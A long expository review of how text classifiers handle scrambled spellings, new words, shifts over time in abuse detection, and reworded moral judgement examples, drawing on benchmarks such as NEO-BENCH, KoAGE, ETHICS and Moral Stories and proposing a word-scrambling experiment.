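The researchers tested whether context can separate the colliding words by hiding one of them in its original sentence and comparing the probabilities BERT gave to the candidates. BERT gave the right word the highest probability about 97% of the time in both versions. However, the rest of the sentence was intact, and there were usually only a few candidates. Always picking the more common candidate might also score well, since "from" is far more common than "form", but the researchers didn't report that baseline. BERT did much worse on some less common pairs. When the right word was "spectre", BERT gave it a higher probability than "sceptre" only 39% of the time.

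In a second experiment, Sperduti and Moreo scrambled every word of four or more letters. They trained small versions of BERT from random weights on Wikipedia in each spelling, then fine-tuned them on eight tasks from GLUE, the set of language benchmarks that Pham and colleagues used.

| Spelling | Training steps | Average, eight tasks | Film reviews (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
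| Normal | 0.5 million | .712 | .847 | .195 |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.5 million | .675 | .785 | .106 |
| Inner letters sorted | 2 million | .709 | .842 | .138 |
| All letters sorted | 0.5 million | .694 | .858 | .072 |
| All letters sorted | 2 million | .694 | .844 | .083 |

By the symmetry argument, a model without word knowledge loses nothing when every word consistently gets a new spelling, so the small losses don't show that these models can read damaged words. The researchers also built a new set of pieces from each version of Wikipedia, which made "pelope" an ordinary token for "people". Accuracy could suffer only because some words ended up with the same spelling and others split differently. With four times as much training, the model trained on sorted inner letters nearly caught up with the normal one, but the normal one got no extra training, so the true gap may be larger.

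Context can often make up for a damaged word when the words around it are intact. When all the words are damaged and the model learned normal spelling, the context is damaged too. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2025 study of large language models in which Wang and colleagues found that what remained of a word's form mattered more than its context.

### What one new word costs

Zheng and colleagues built NEO-BENCH from 2,505 English words and phrases that emerged around 2020 to 2023. They started with uncommon words on Reddit, used Google search trends to discard those that didn't look new, and checked the remaining 9,590 by hand, which left about a thousand. Another 1,100 came from news headlines with patterns such as "___: What is it?", and 400 came from existing lists. Some entries name new things, such as "long covid". Others combine familiar parts, like "doomscrolling", or give an old word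 a new meaning, like "ice" for a petrol or diesel car that blocks a charging space.

The benchmark has four tasks: translating a sentence into Chinese, choosing the missing word in a passage, defining a word, and predicting it in a passage. In a preliminary test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation systems translated 34% to 47% of 100 sentences correctly. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the new word in each sentence with a common one that fitted, the systems translated 67% to 73% correctly.

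Translation tests probably exaggerate the problem for classifiers. The common words weren't synonyms, and a new English word may have no Chinese equivalent. Even for the 64 words that GPT-4 handled correctly in the other tests, it produced a good translation only 53% of the time. A classifier can give the right label without understanding a word that doesn't affect the label.

The benchmark also gives some evidence that splitting words into small pieces is not the main difficulty. Words for new things were split into the smallest pieces, averaging 2.36 characters, compared with 2.98 for words made of familiar parts. Yet models defined and translated the words for new things correctly more often than the rest. Pieces with a misleading meaning may therefore do more harm than pieces with no meaning. Popularity could also explain the difference, because most of the words too rare for search-trend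 data were combinations of familiar parts.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues turned part of NEO-BENCH into a classification test. They labelled 341 Reddit sentences as hateful or not, then checked whether 20 models changed their answers when a new word replaced an ordinary one. GPT-4o changed 9.4% of its answers and GPT-3.5 14.9%, while Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, changed 2.9%. Models changed their answers most often when the new word was built from familiar parts, which again fits the idea that the parts of a word can mislead a model.

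These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models change their answers when one ordinary word replaces another. Some of the changed answers may also have been right, since Di Bonaventura and colleagues treat the paired words as equal in meaning, but Zheng and colleagues say they chose words that merely fit. Models that gave every sentence the same label had macro-F1 scores of about .485, which implies only about 6% of the sentences, or roughly 20 of the 341, were hateful.

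### Words newer than the model

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 language models on Korean words and recorded when each word first appeared. This allows a comparison between words from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for older words, then for newer ones.

| Model | Define the word alone | Define it, given one sentence that uses it | Choose it from four options for a gap |
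|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1 / 7.1 | 45.2 / 31.6 | 90.5 / 84.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 / 25.8 | 71.9 / 51.8 | 98.3 / 94.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 / 11.2 | 62.2 / 41.8 | 92.8 / 86.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 / 19.5 | 70.0 / 41.5 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
| Average of 13 proprietary models | 34.7 / 11.1 | 51.7 / 31.2 | 91.1 / 83.3 |
| Average of 8 open-weight models | 11.1 / 1.1 | 31.4 / 15.3 | 76.5 / 59.8 |

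One sentence of context raised the proprietary models' score on newer words from 11.1% to 31.2%. They did far better when they only had to choose the word that fitted a gap, even with words they couldn't define. Classification is probably closer to this task than to writing a definition, because the model picks from a short list and a rough idea is often enough. (The 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol probably rests on few words, since its cutoff was February 2026 and the collection has only 237 entries from 2025 and 2026.)

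A model's cutoff date is also a poor guide to which words it can define. In a comparison of five models by year, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. People have written little about such words by then, so these words are closer to rare than to familiar. Slang and other colloquial words were the hardest, and half of those were blends or abbreviations that leave out parts of the original words.

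Developers can help by putting a definition in the prompt. Kim and colleagues tested this on a task about how a word was formed, such as by blending or abbreviation. A definition raised the proprietary models' average from 48.5% to 59.3% on newer words, but only from 53.9% to 57.2% on older ones. They suggest that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct. If the same is true of meanings, a definition would help least with words like "gammon", whose old meaning would interfere with the new one. This evidence is only indirect, because identifying how a word was formed is very different from labelling posts.

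Words whose meanings have changed are largely missing from the new benchmarks. Kim and colleagues exclude them, as does *KoNeoBench* (2026), another collection of Korean words, because it is hard to tell when a new meaning first appeared.

### Abuse detection over time

Classifiers of hate speech and other abuse are especially vulnerable to shifts over time, because the targets and vocabulary of abuse change with the news. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a dictionary of hateful terms spanning more than a century, describes sharp drops in performance on text from distant periods as a consistent finding. But the size of the drop varies widely.

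Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, split five datasets both randomly and by date. The split by date used the oldest 70% of posts for training and the newest 15% for testing. Each cell of the table shows the macro-F1 for the random split, followed by the macro-F1 for the split by date.

| Dataset | Period covered | Logistic regression on word counts | Fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa |
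|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 79.2 → 63.2 | 83.3 → 66.3 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 75.4 → 71.7 | 74.9 → 65.1 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 70.6 → 71.8 | 73.4 → 72.7 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 84.2 → 85.4 | 88.5 → 88.0 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 73.0 → 68.5 | 77.5 → 76.8 |

Pretraining and word pieces did not reliably protect BERT against unseen words. Compared with logistic regression, which can't use unseen words at all, BERT lost less on the Chinese posts but more on the Italian ones. In an earlier Italian study by Florio and colleagues (2020), however, BERT lost less than a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Over six months of test data, BERT lost 0.227 points of F1 and the support vector machine lost 0.284.

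The later tweets in the first English dataset were probably not harder to label than the random test set. Jin, Mu and colleagues also prompted OpenAssistant, a 30-billion-parameter language model, without training it on the dataset. It scored 64.3 on the random test set and 71.5 on the later tweets, so the later tweets were apparently easier, at least for that model. It also did better on them than RoBERTa, which had trained on thousands of labelled examples from earlier years.

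The classifier's accuracy stayed stable on the Chinese dataset even though the posts span a long period. All the posts concern sexism, and the researchers suggest that this narrow range of topics explains the stability. If they are right, changes in topic affect accuracy more than the passage of time. Differences in language and collection method could also explain the result.

### New words, new topics and changed meanings

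Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, measure three kinds of change separately. Their measure of vocabulary change uses the n content words in a text and each word's share P(w) of the content words in the training data:

vocabulary drift = −(1/n) × (the sum of log P(w))

A word that makes up one in 1,000 content words adds 6.9 to the sum, and a word that makes up one in 100,000 adds 11.5. The measure for structure applies the same idea to sequences of parts of speech. The measure for changed meanings compares a word's embeddings in the training data with its embedding in the new text, which can distinguish "sick" meaning ill from "sick" meaning very cool.

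Together, these measures predicted accuracy on new kinds of text with 16.8% less error on average than earlier measures. But they can't show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from new words rather than new topics, because a new topic also makes rare words common.

The pandemic shows how closely the two are connected. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) trained two classifiers on comments that moderators at a German newspaper had accepted or rejected. One training set ended before November 2019, while the other was the same size but drew about a third of its comments from the test period. Both classifiers used a fixed list of 3,000 common words and word pairs.

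| Test month | F1, older comments only | F1, some from the test period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | .655 | .693 |
| January 2020 | .641 | .651 |
| March 2020 | .525 | .642 |
| June 2020 | .473 | .572 |

"Corona" occurred 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April. The gap between the classifiers grew from 1 point in January to almost 12 in March. Unseen words like "corona" probably contributed to this, but the pandemic also brought new arguments.

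Between November and June, the classifier trained partly on comments from those months still lost 12 points, compared with 18 for the other. Two thirds of its training set was older, and the later comments may also have been harder to judge.

In a second test, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into four-month periods and trained one classifier on each. Classifiers lost up to 0.31 points of F1 when tested on periods later than their training data, but little or nothing on earlier ones. This is some evidence that unseen words matter. Two periods differ in topic by the same amount whichever one is used for training, but a classifier trained on the later one has seen many of the earlier one's words, because news stories build on earlier ones. However, the last period fell during the pandemic, and its comments may have been harder to classify for other reasons.

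*ParsHate* (2026) found losses in the other direction. A Llama 3 model trained on Persian posts from 2020 to early 2023 did worse on earlier posts, dating back to 2013. The training posts and the earlier posts came from different datasets, so differences in how people chose and labelled them may have added to the loss.

A falling score can also have causes other than language. Di Bonaventura and colleagues prompted 20 models to label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from .762 to .603, even though all the posts predated its training cutoff. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older word associations.

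But hateful posts also became rarer in the data. One model called essentially every post harmless, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. In 2017, GPT-4o's scores correspond to catching 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging 31% of the others. With the same rates and only 29% hateful posts,

F1 = 2 × 0.29 × 0.81 / (2 × 0.29 × 0.81 + 0.71 × 0.31 + 0.29 × 0.19) ≈ .63

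The changed mix of posts could therefore account for about four fifths of GPT-4o's decline.

None of these studies measured how much of the lost accuracy comes from new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues chose not to separate changes in topic, meaning and tone because doing so is so difficult. The best available interpretation is that new words reduce accuracy most when they arrive with a new topic, as in the pandemic. A tester could separate the effects of new words and new topics by replacing only the new words in recent posts with older equivalents and measuring how much of the lost accuracy returns.

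### Training on recent text

Newer training data helps more than additional training data. Justen and colleagues raised their classifier's overall score from .590 to .632 by replacing some of the old comments with recent ones, without enlarging the training set. Florio and colleagues found that adding tweets from closer to the test period greatly improved their classifiers, but simply adding more tweets did not.

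Developers can add recent data and still keep older data. In *ParsHate*, training on posts from every year gave steadier results than training on recent posts alone, although the comparison again involves two different datasets. A developer who only needs to classify new posts may still prefer to drop old ones, but studying an archive requires examples from the whole period.

Regular updates don't guarantee a good classifier. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested TimeLMs, a series of models that developers keep training on new social media posts. These models changed only 0.3% of their answers when a new word appeared, but their average score on the Reddit posts was .372, lower than the .391 of the model that labeled essentially everything harmless. Training on examples that people wrote to mislead classifiers didn't help either. A RoBERTa model scored .598 after one round of this training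 and between .553 and .592 after further rounds.

Labelling new posts takes time, so a developer might want a language model to write examples of new slang instead. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, found large differences between slang from GPT-4o and Llama 3 and entries in an online slang dictionary. The models' slang consisted mostly of invented words, while human slang was split more evenly between new words and new meanings of old words. Human slang was often sexual or profane, whereas the models' slang was more positive and vague. Training data written by these models would contain few old words with new meanings, which are the hardest for an abuse classifier to recognise, and little of the language it is supposed to detect.

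## Moral judgement classifiers and changes of wording

A moral judgement classifier can fail on sentences that contain only familiar words. Most people would disapprove of a child who hands out cigarettes at school but not of one who hands out candy cigarettes, although the descriptions differ by one common word. Small edits probably change the correct label more often in moral judgement than in film reviews or news topics. A tester therefore has to decide, based on what the labels mean, whether each edit should change a good classifier's answer.

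### What the labels mean

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a collection of over 130,000 examples in five tasks, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They wanted judgements that most people share, so they left out scenarios their annotators disagreed on.

| Task | What the classifier reads | What the label means |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | A first-person account of an action | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong |
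| Justice | A claim and a reason for it | Whether the reason is a good one |
| Deontology | A request and an excuse, or a role and a duty | Whether the excuse or duty is reasonable |
| Virtue | A scenario and a character trait | Whether the person shows that trait |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenarios | Which is more pleasant for the person in it |

The Justice examples come in groups of four that differ by only a few words, two of them reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, "I deserve a refund because" might be followed by "the kettle arrived broken" and "the kettle never arrived" in the reasonable examples, and by "I got bored of the kettle" and "my neighbour bought a kettle" in the unreasonable ones. A group counts as correct only if the classifier labels all four examples correctly, so random guessing would score about 6.3% (0.5⁴). A classifier that used only the shared words would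 give all four the same label and score zero.

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) has a first part, the Anecdotes, with 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers vote on who was in the wrong, choosing the author, the other person, everybody, nobody, or "more information needed", and the label is the option with the most votes. The second part, the Dilemmas, pairs two short actions taken from the stories' titles, and the label shows which one paid workers found less ethical.

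The median story has only eight votes, so some labels depend on who happened to vote. Suppose 60% of the forum's readers would blame the author of a story and 40% the other person. With eight voters, the majority blames the other person 17% of the time, and the votes tie 23% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the majority opinion of the whole community would still be marked wrong on many such stories.

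*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of short stories that paid workers wrote around given norms, such as a rule about returning lost property. Each story has seven sentences: the norm, a situation, an intention, an action that follows the norm, an action that breaks it, and a consequence of each action. "Moral" here means following the stated norm. If the norm is to be loyal to friends, lying to protect a friend who shoplifted could count as moral, although many people would object.

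Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained the Allen Institute for AI's model Delphi on judgements from Moral Stories, the Commonsense part of ETHICS, a collection of everyday social rules and a collection of texts about social bias, but not on the Scruples stories. They also reworded many examples as questions, so Delphi saw both "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags" and "Is Mike going to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags ok?" This prepares a model for changes in sentence form but offers little protection against synonyms, because the content words hardly change.

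### The ordinary and the hard test

ETHICS has two test sets for each task. For the Hard Test, Hendrycks and colleagues used adversarial filtering, in which trained models help select examples that such models tend to get wrong. The table shows results for two of the tasks. The Commonsense score is the percentage of correct answers, and the Justice score is the percentage of groups of four in which every answer is correct.

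| Model | Commonsense, ordinary | Commonsense, hard | Justice, ordinary | Justice, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Average of word embeddings | 62.9 | 44.0 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 | 48.7 | 26.0 | 7.6 |
| BERT-large | 88.5 | 51.1 | 32.7 | 11.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 63.4 | 56.7 | 38.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 | 59.0 | 59.9 | 38.2 |

The model in the second row averages the embeddings of all the words in the text, so word order doesn't affect its output. On the ordinary Commonsense test it did 13 points better than guessing, about a third of BERT-base's margin. Individual words carry some information about the label, but much less than in film reviews.

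BERT-base's fall from 86.5% to 48.7% is not a safe measure of how much of its accuracy came from shallow features, because the test examples were filtered. If a tester selects examples that models like BERT get wrong, BERT will do badly on them whatever the cause of its mistakes, including wrong labels and scenarios that are hard for everyone. Two of the scores are below 50%, which neither ignorance of the task nor a missing cue would produce on its own.

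Comparisons within the Hard Test are more useful. RoBERTa-large has nearly the same design and size as BERT-large, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text. It did only 1.9 points better on the ordinary Commonsense test but 12.3 points better on the hard one, so the large difference between the models appeared only on the hard test. If errors are independent, RoBERTa-large's 56.7% on the ordinary Justice test corresponds to about 87% on single examples, and its 38.0% on the hard one to about 79%. BERT-base's 7.6% on the hard Justice test corresponds to 53%.

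All of these models date from 2018 to 2020, and their scores are out of date. In 2022, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman reported that a large language model with a new prompting method did better than people on part of ETHICS. More recent work uses ETHICS more as a source of short texts to edit than as a test.

### What single words predict

Lourie and colleagues looked for verbs that go with more or less ethical actions in the Dilemmas. For each action, a program found the main verb, and they calculated

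likelihood ratio = P(verb | less ethical) / P(verb | more ethical)

Every pair contains one action of each kind, so the ratio is the verb's count in the less ethical actions divided by its count in the more ethical ones. The last column gives the z value from Gardner and colleagues' test for suspicious words, calculated from the same counts.

| Verb | In the more ethical action | In the less ethical action | Likelihood ratio | z |
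|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordering | 31 | 3 | 0.10 | 4.8 |
| asking | 1,202 | 676 | 0.56 | 12.1 |
| wanting | 3,762 | 2,846 | 0.76 | 11.3 |
| lying | 48 | 132 | 2.75 | 6.3 |
| visiting | 22 | 64 | 2.91 | 4.5 |
| ruining | 18 | 92 | 5.11 | 7.1 |
| causing | 11 | 57 | 5.18 | 5.6 |

(The z values are somewhat too high, because the same action can appear in two pairs.)

The strongest links are with rare verbs. "Causing" is a good cue but occurs only 68 times, while "wanting", the most common verb, is in the more ethical action only 57% of the time. Some links make sense because people mostly speak of "ruining" or "causing" something when the result is bad. The link with "visiting" is more puzzling. It may arise because the analysis uses only the verb, while some of the actions are negative, such as "not offering to pick up my friend". If many of the "visiting" cases were about not visiting someone,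 the verb would be a cue for neglect.

To test how well a classifier can do with such cues, Lourie and colleagues trained classifiers on counts of words and short phrases. The table gives macro-F1 on the test sets. The last row gives the estimated score of a hypothetical classifier that predicts exactly how the whole community would vote on each case.

| Classifier | Dilemmas | Anecdotes |
|---|---|---|
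| Random labels in the right proportions | .505 | .191 |
| Logistic regression on words and phrases | .643 | .192 |
| BERT | .720 | .216 |
| RoBERTa | .746 | .305 |
| People | .804 | .490 |
| Estimated maximum | .846 | .707 |

On the Dilemmas, counting words and phrases closes more than half of the performance gap between random labels and RoBERTa, but on the full stories, logistic regression closes none of it. Lourie and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the texts. A Dilemma describes one action in a few words, whereas a story has several people who each do several things and give reasons for them, so "lying" could describe the author or the person who wronged the author.

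Another word-counting method, complement naive Bayes, had an F1 score of .229 on the stories, slightly above BERT's. However, the word-counting methods' probabilities were no better than giving each of the five options 20%, while BERT's were clearly better. BERT therefore seems to have learned something beyond words about how divided the votes would be, which F1 doesn't measure.

Emelin and colleagues tested for word cues by changing how they split the data. In one split, they looked for words that occur mostly in moral or mostly in immoral actions, and put the stories with the fewest of these words into the test set. In another, they tested on the stories whose moral and immoral actions had the most similar wording. Both splits made the task harder by similar amounts when the classifier saw only the action. The word cues mattered less when it also saw the norm, the situation and the intention.

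In Emelin and colleagues' results, more context also raised accuracy in general, from about 84% with the action alone to 92% with the norm added and 99% with the consequences as well. They point out that the last gain comes mostly from a shortcut. The workers tended to give moral actions happy consequences and immoral ones unhappy consequences, so a classifier could reach nearly 100% by judging whether the story ends well. Relying on the norm is not a shortcut, because the label depends on it by definition.

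The 84% score for actions alone resembles the hypothesis-only scores on SNLI, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on word cues, because people can often guess which actions break a norm without reading it. The drop on the test sets with fewer word cues is better evidence that part of the 84% came from those cues.

### Test examples that the classifier has already seen

A moral dataset can also be easy because the same texts appear in the training and test data. *Re-thinking the ETHICS utilitarianism task*, a report by the GitHub user danielmamay, found substantial overlap of this kind in the Utilitarianism part of ETHICS. It also found that the training and test data differ markedly in other ways, and that the labels are hard to reproduce, which limits the accuracy any model can reach.

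Overlap matters for vocabulary replacement tests because it gives accuracy one more way to fall. Suppose a fifth of the test examples also occur in the training data, and a classifier has memorised those and gets 75% of the others right. Its accuracy is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%

If a tester then replaces a few words with perfect synonyms, the classifier may no longer match the memorised texts. It would then have to classify them as it does new texts, and its accuracy would drop to 75%. The 5-point loss would look like reliance on particular words, even though the edits had not changed the classifier's rule for new texts. Testers should therefore remove duplicates before editing, or report the results for new texts separately.

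### Missed changes and false alarms

A single accuracy figure for all edits doesn't show whether a classifier misses changes that matter or reacts to changes that don't. These opposite faults need different remedies, since making a classifier less sensitive to wording would reduce the false alarms but probably increase the misses.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, measured both for a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on Moral Stories. In this student project, Fitzgerald chose and wrote most of the edits himself, using the first 333 rows of the dataset. The edits that should change the label altered as few words as possible, often three to five. One replaced "cigarettes" with "candy cigarettes" in a story about a girl's gifts to her classmates.

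Other edits slanted the wording without changing the events. Some stated a false verdict, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", and others only implied one. Fitzgerald also replaced the norms and had ChatGPT swap the characters' genders and names.

In the paper's summary, accuracy falls from 99.8% to 51% on label-changing edits and to 77% on slanted wording. But the 99.8% is the figure Fitzgerald cites for Emelin and colleagues' model, while his own classifier scored 99.55% on 2,000 unedited rows. The 77% applies only to verdicts stated outright. Because the classifier was right about nearly all the unedited texts, its accuracy on the edited ones can be converted into the share of answers that changed.

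| Edit | Should the label change? | Number of edits | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Yes | 35 | 71% |
| Occupation | Yes | 15 | 53% |
| Behaviour | Yes | 107 | 51% |
| Object | Yes | 23 | 26% |
| All label-changing edits | Yes | 188 | 52% |
| False verdict, stated | No | 227 | 23% |
| False verdict, implied | No | 101 | 41% |
| Different norm | No | 333 | 2% |
| Different names or genders | No | 324 | 0% |

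The 52% score means that the classifier responded correctly to roughly half of the edits. Every edit changed the right answer, so a classifier that kept its old answers would have scored about 0%. When the edit replaced the object that decided the case, the classifier was wrong about three quarters of the time, much worse than guessing between the two labels. It changed its answer more often when Fitzgerald merely hinted at a false verdict than when he replaced the deciding object, although with only 23 objects this difference could be due to chance.

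Fitzgerald suggests that objects are easy to miss because a norm treats them as interchangeable, and because Moral Stories presents the setting first and in its own sentence. Another explanation fits the classifier's near-perfect baseline better. It was trained on consequences as well as actions, and the consequences alone are nearly enough to predict the label. If an edited story kept its unhappy consequence, a classifier that judged by the ending would have given the same answer. This would also explain why a new norm hardly mattered. Fitzgerald attributes that to the classifier having learned the norms in training, and writes that it trained on every combination of moral and immoral actions and consequences. If it did, the consequence could not have revealed the label, but that is hard to reconcile with Emelin and colleagues' account of the 99%. Repeating the experiment without consequences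 in the input would settle which explanation is right.

Some of the false alarms may not be mistakes either. Fitzgerald compares "throwing away children's clothes" with "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children", and concedes that the second version suggests that donating them would have been easy. A reader who judges it more harshly is responding to that extra information. This concern applies much less to the stated verdicts, because the claim that Sam behaved morally should not excuse the shooting, yet the classifier still changed 23% of its answers in those cases.

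The zeros for names and genders are encouraging but not surprising. If the classifier normally makes a mistake on 0.45% of texts, it has a 23% chance (0.9955³²⁴) of making none on 324 texts. A test of this size can rule out a large demographic bias, but not one that affects one text in a few hundred.

Fitzgerald's overall accuracy of 83.7% is best ignored, because it depends on how many edits of each kind the test included. The counts match that figure only if it includes the 657 changes of norm, name and gender that had almost no effect. Without them, the classifier was right about 332 of 516 texts, or 64%.

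Large language models have shown similar weaknesses. Albrecht and colleagues' model outperformed people on part of ETHICS, but they could easily write new examples that misled it and could reverse its answers by altering existing ones. Its errors differed systematically from those of people, and on some examples larger models did worse than smaller ones. These models are now four years old, so the findings are better evidence that a high average score can hide such errors than that current systems make them.

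### Contrast sets from 2026

*ProMoral-Bench* (2026) contains a contrast set designed to measure misses and false alarms separately. It has 200 pairs based on ETHICS, 100 with an edit that reverses the judgement and 100 with one that doesn't. Each edit makes a single change in meaning, such as a negation, a different person or a new circumstance. Three of the researchers independently decided whether each edit reversed the judgement.

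The annotators agreed on all 100 edits that preserve the label and disagreed on seven of those that change it. One of the seven replaced "snail" with "mosquito" in "I crushed a snail with my foot". Another replaced "my victims" with "my friends" in a sentence about experiments, and the annotators disagreed about whether it still sounded sinister. In each case the majority view became the correct answer.

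A careful model that gave the minority's answer on all seven would therefore score 93% on the label-changing edits and 100% on the others. Small differences between models near the top of the scale for label-changing edits mean little. The true level of disagreement is probably higher, because the three annotators were computer scientists in the United States who had worked on the edits together. People elsewhere may see mosquitoes, snails or experiments differently.

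Counting changed labels can miss an effect too small to change a text's label. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) avoids this by comparing ratings. It uses 1,008 Justice examples from the Hard Test, in 252 groups of four. It measures whether an emotion brings the ratings of reasonable and unreasonable claims closer together ("contrast collapse") or reverses their order ("contrast flip").

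Suppose a model rates the two reasonable claims in a group 4.2 and 3.8 out of 5, and the two unreasonable ones 2.2 and 1.8, for averages of 4.0 and 2.0. If the narrator's anger changes the ratings to 3.5 and 3.3 for the reasonable claims and 2.9 and 2.7 for the others, the averages become 3.4 and 2.8, and the difference between them shrinks from 2.0 to 0.6. With a cutoff of 3, all four labels would still be correct, so an ordinary test would detect no change, although the model is now much closer to a mistake. The same two measures could be applied to synonym tests to measure how much of the distinction between right and wrong remains after a change of wording.

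### Transfer to new topics

The edits so far stay within one dataset. A harder question is whether a classifier recognises the same moral concern when people express it in the vocabulary of another topic. Researchers often study this with moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that explains ethical disagreements by how much weight people give to a few basic concerns, such as care and fairness. The classifier predicts which of these concerns a social media post expresses.

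The simplest moral judgement classifiers use a dictionary of words for each moral concern. They cannot recognise an appeal to fairness that uses none of the listed words, and they react to "fair" in "the weather was fair". Pretraining partly protects fine-tuned models from these errors. In 2022, Liscio and colleagues tested BERT on seven topics and found that it could transfer some of what it had learned to a new topic, but further training on the new topic could make it perform worse on the old ones.

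Like the abuse detection studies in the previous section, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of new words from the effect of new topics. Replacing only the topic words would help here too. If a classifier recognises "They treat nurses unfairly" but not "They treat goalkeepers unfairly", the change of topic word caused the error.

### Whether the labels are sound

*Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) argues that ETHICS doesn't test whether a model follows the moral theories its tasks are named after. The Deontology examples test whether the model understands moral rules, and the Utilitarianism examples test whether it knows which experiences are pleasant. A deontologist and a utilitarian could agree on the answers to all of them, since their theories differ over what makes an action right, not over whether a trip to the dentist is unpleasant. The paper also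 objects to the choice of theories, because deontology and virtue ethics are broad families, while utilitarianism is only one form of consequentialism.

Another objection concerns whose judgements the labels record. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality. Its answers were sometimes inconsistent, but they tended to follow the moral principles of the demographic groups that supplied the labels. Fitzgerald discusses critics who go further. They regard ethics as something people keep revising through argument, so any fixed set of labels records the views of one group at one time. On this view, Delphi's "you should do your homework" means that its annotators think doing homework is good.

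These objections limit the label-changing tests most. A tester can only say that a classifier missed a change if they know the right answer after the edit, and the critics dispute that answer. If a classifier gives the snail and the mosquito the same label, it may have overlooked the change of animal, or it may have learned from people who don't think the change matters. All seven disagreements in *ProMoral-Bench* were about edits meant to change the judgement, which fits this pattern.

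Tests with edits that should preserve the label depend much less on the labels being right, because the tester only has to know that the old and new texts describe the same action. A classifier that condemns "I pocketed the wallet" but accepts "I put the wallet in my pocket and kept it" is inconsistent under any moral theory and any culture's norms, so the critics' arguments do not apply to this fault. They are still a reason not to treat consistency as success, because a classifier can consistently apply one group's prejudices.

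The objections also apply to adding edited examples to the training data, which Fitzgerald recommends as a remedy for objects and wording. More examples like the candy cigarettes would probably teach a classifier to take objects into account, but they would also teach it the opinions of whoever wrote the new labels. A small team of editors is likely to have less varied opinions than the hundreds of workers who produced the original data. Fitzgerald's other proposals are meant to avoid this. A classifier could request missing details before it answers, or take the culture of the people involved as input, so that it predicts a particular group's judgement.

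### A scrambling experiment for moral judgement

None of these studies replaces the vocabulary of a moral dataset consistently across the training and test data, as Wu and colleagues did for film reviews and sentence pairs. Such an experiment could show how much a moral classifier depends on prior knowledge of words. It would also avoid much of the dispute over labels, because each story would keep its original label and the experiment would measure only how well a classifier can still learn to predict it.

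Moral Stories would suit a vocabulary replacement test well because its labels depend on a stated norm. Suppose the norm is "It is wrong to steal from friends" and the action is "Sam steals a wallet from his friend". A replacement list for the content words could turn these into "It is green to paint from lamps" and "Sam paints a river from his lamp". A classifier could learn from other examples that "green" marks forbidden actions. It could then match Sam's action to the norm and label it "immoral" without having learned that "paint" replaced "steal".

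A bag-of-words classifier can't judge an action against a norm. An action is immoral if it matches what the norm forbids and moral if it matches what the norm recommends, so the label depends on a combination of two facts, which a sum of separate word weights can't represent. Replacing words consistently doesn't hurt a learner that has no word knowledge, so success on scrambled stories isn't interesting by itself, but a score clearly above the bag-of-words score would be.

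The experiment would need at least five conditions, all without the consequences, which would otherwise give away the label:

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Original text | The starting point |
| One list for the whole story | Removes the classifier's knowledge of the content words but keeps repetitions |
| One list for the norm, another for the rest | Also removes the repetitions between norm and action |
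| A new random word at every occurrence | Shows how much the function words and text length give away |
| The action alone, with one list | Shows what a classifier can relearn without the norm |

In each condition, the tester would train pretrained RoBERTa, the same network with random starting weights, a bag-of-words classifier, and a classifier that uses only function words and text length. The replacements should match the originals in part of speech and frequency. The tester should draw several lists, because one list might by chance contain near-synonyms, such as "rob" for "steal" or "bad" for "wrong". Pseudowords would be worth trying too.

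The table shows how to read the main outcomes for RoBERTa with one list for the whole story.

| Result on scrambled stories | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Close to the random network and the bag-of-words classifier | It relearned which new words go with which label |
| Well above both, but not with separate lists | It compares the words of the norm with those of the action |
| Well above both, even with separate lists | It uses word order or function words |
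| Close to chance | The training data are too few to relearn the words |

The second outcome seems most likely for stories whose actions repeat words from their norms, given how well BERT did on Wu and colleagues' scrambled sentence pairs. But many actions don't repeat any. If the norm is about stealing and Sam "slips the watch into his pocket", the classifier has to link the action to stealing using knowledge that scrambling removes. The tester should therefore report results separately for stories with and without shared words. If the input is the action alone, the pretrained network will probably lose most of its advantage over the random one.

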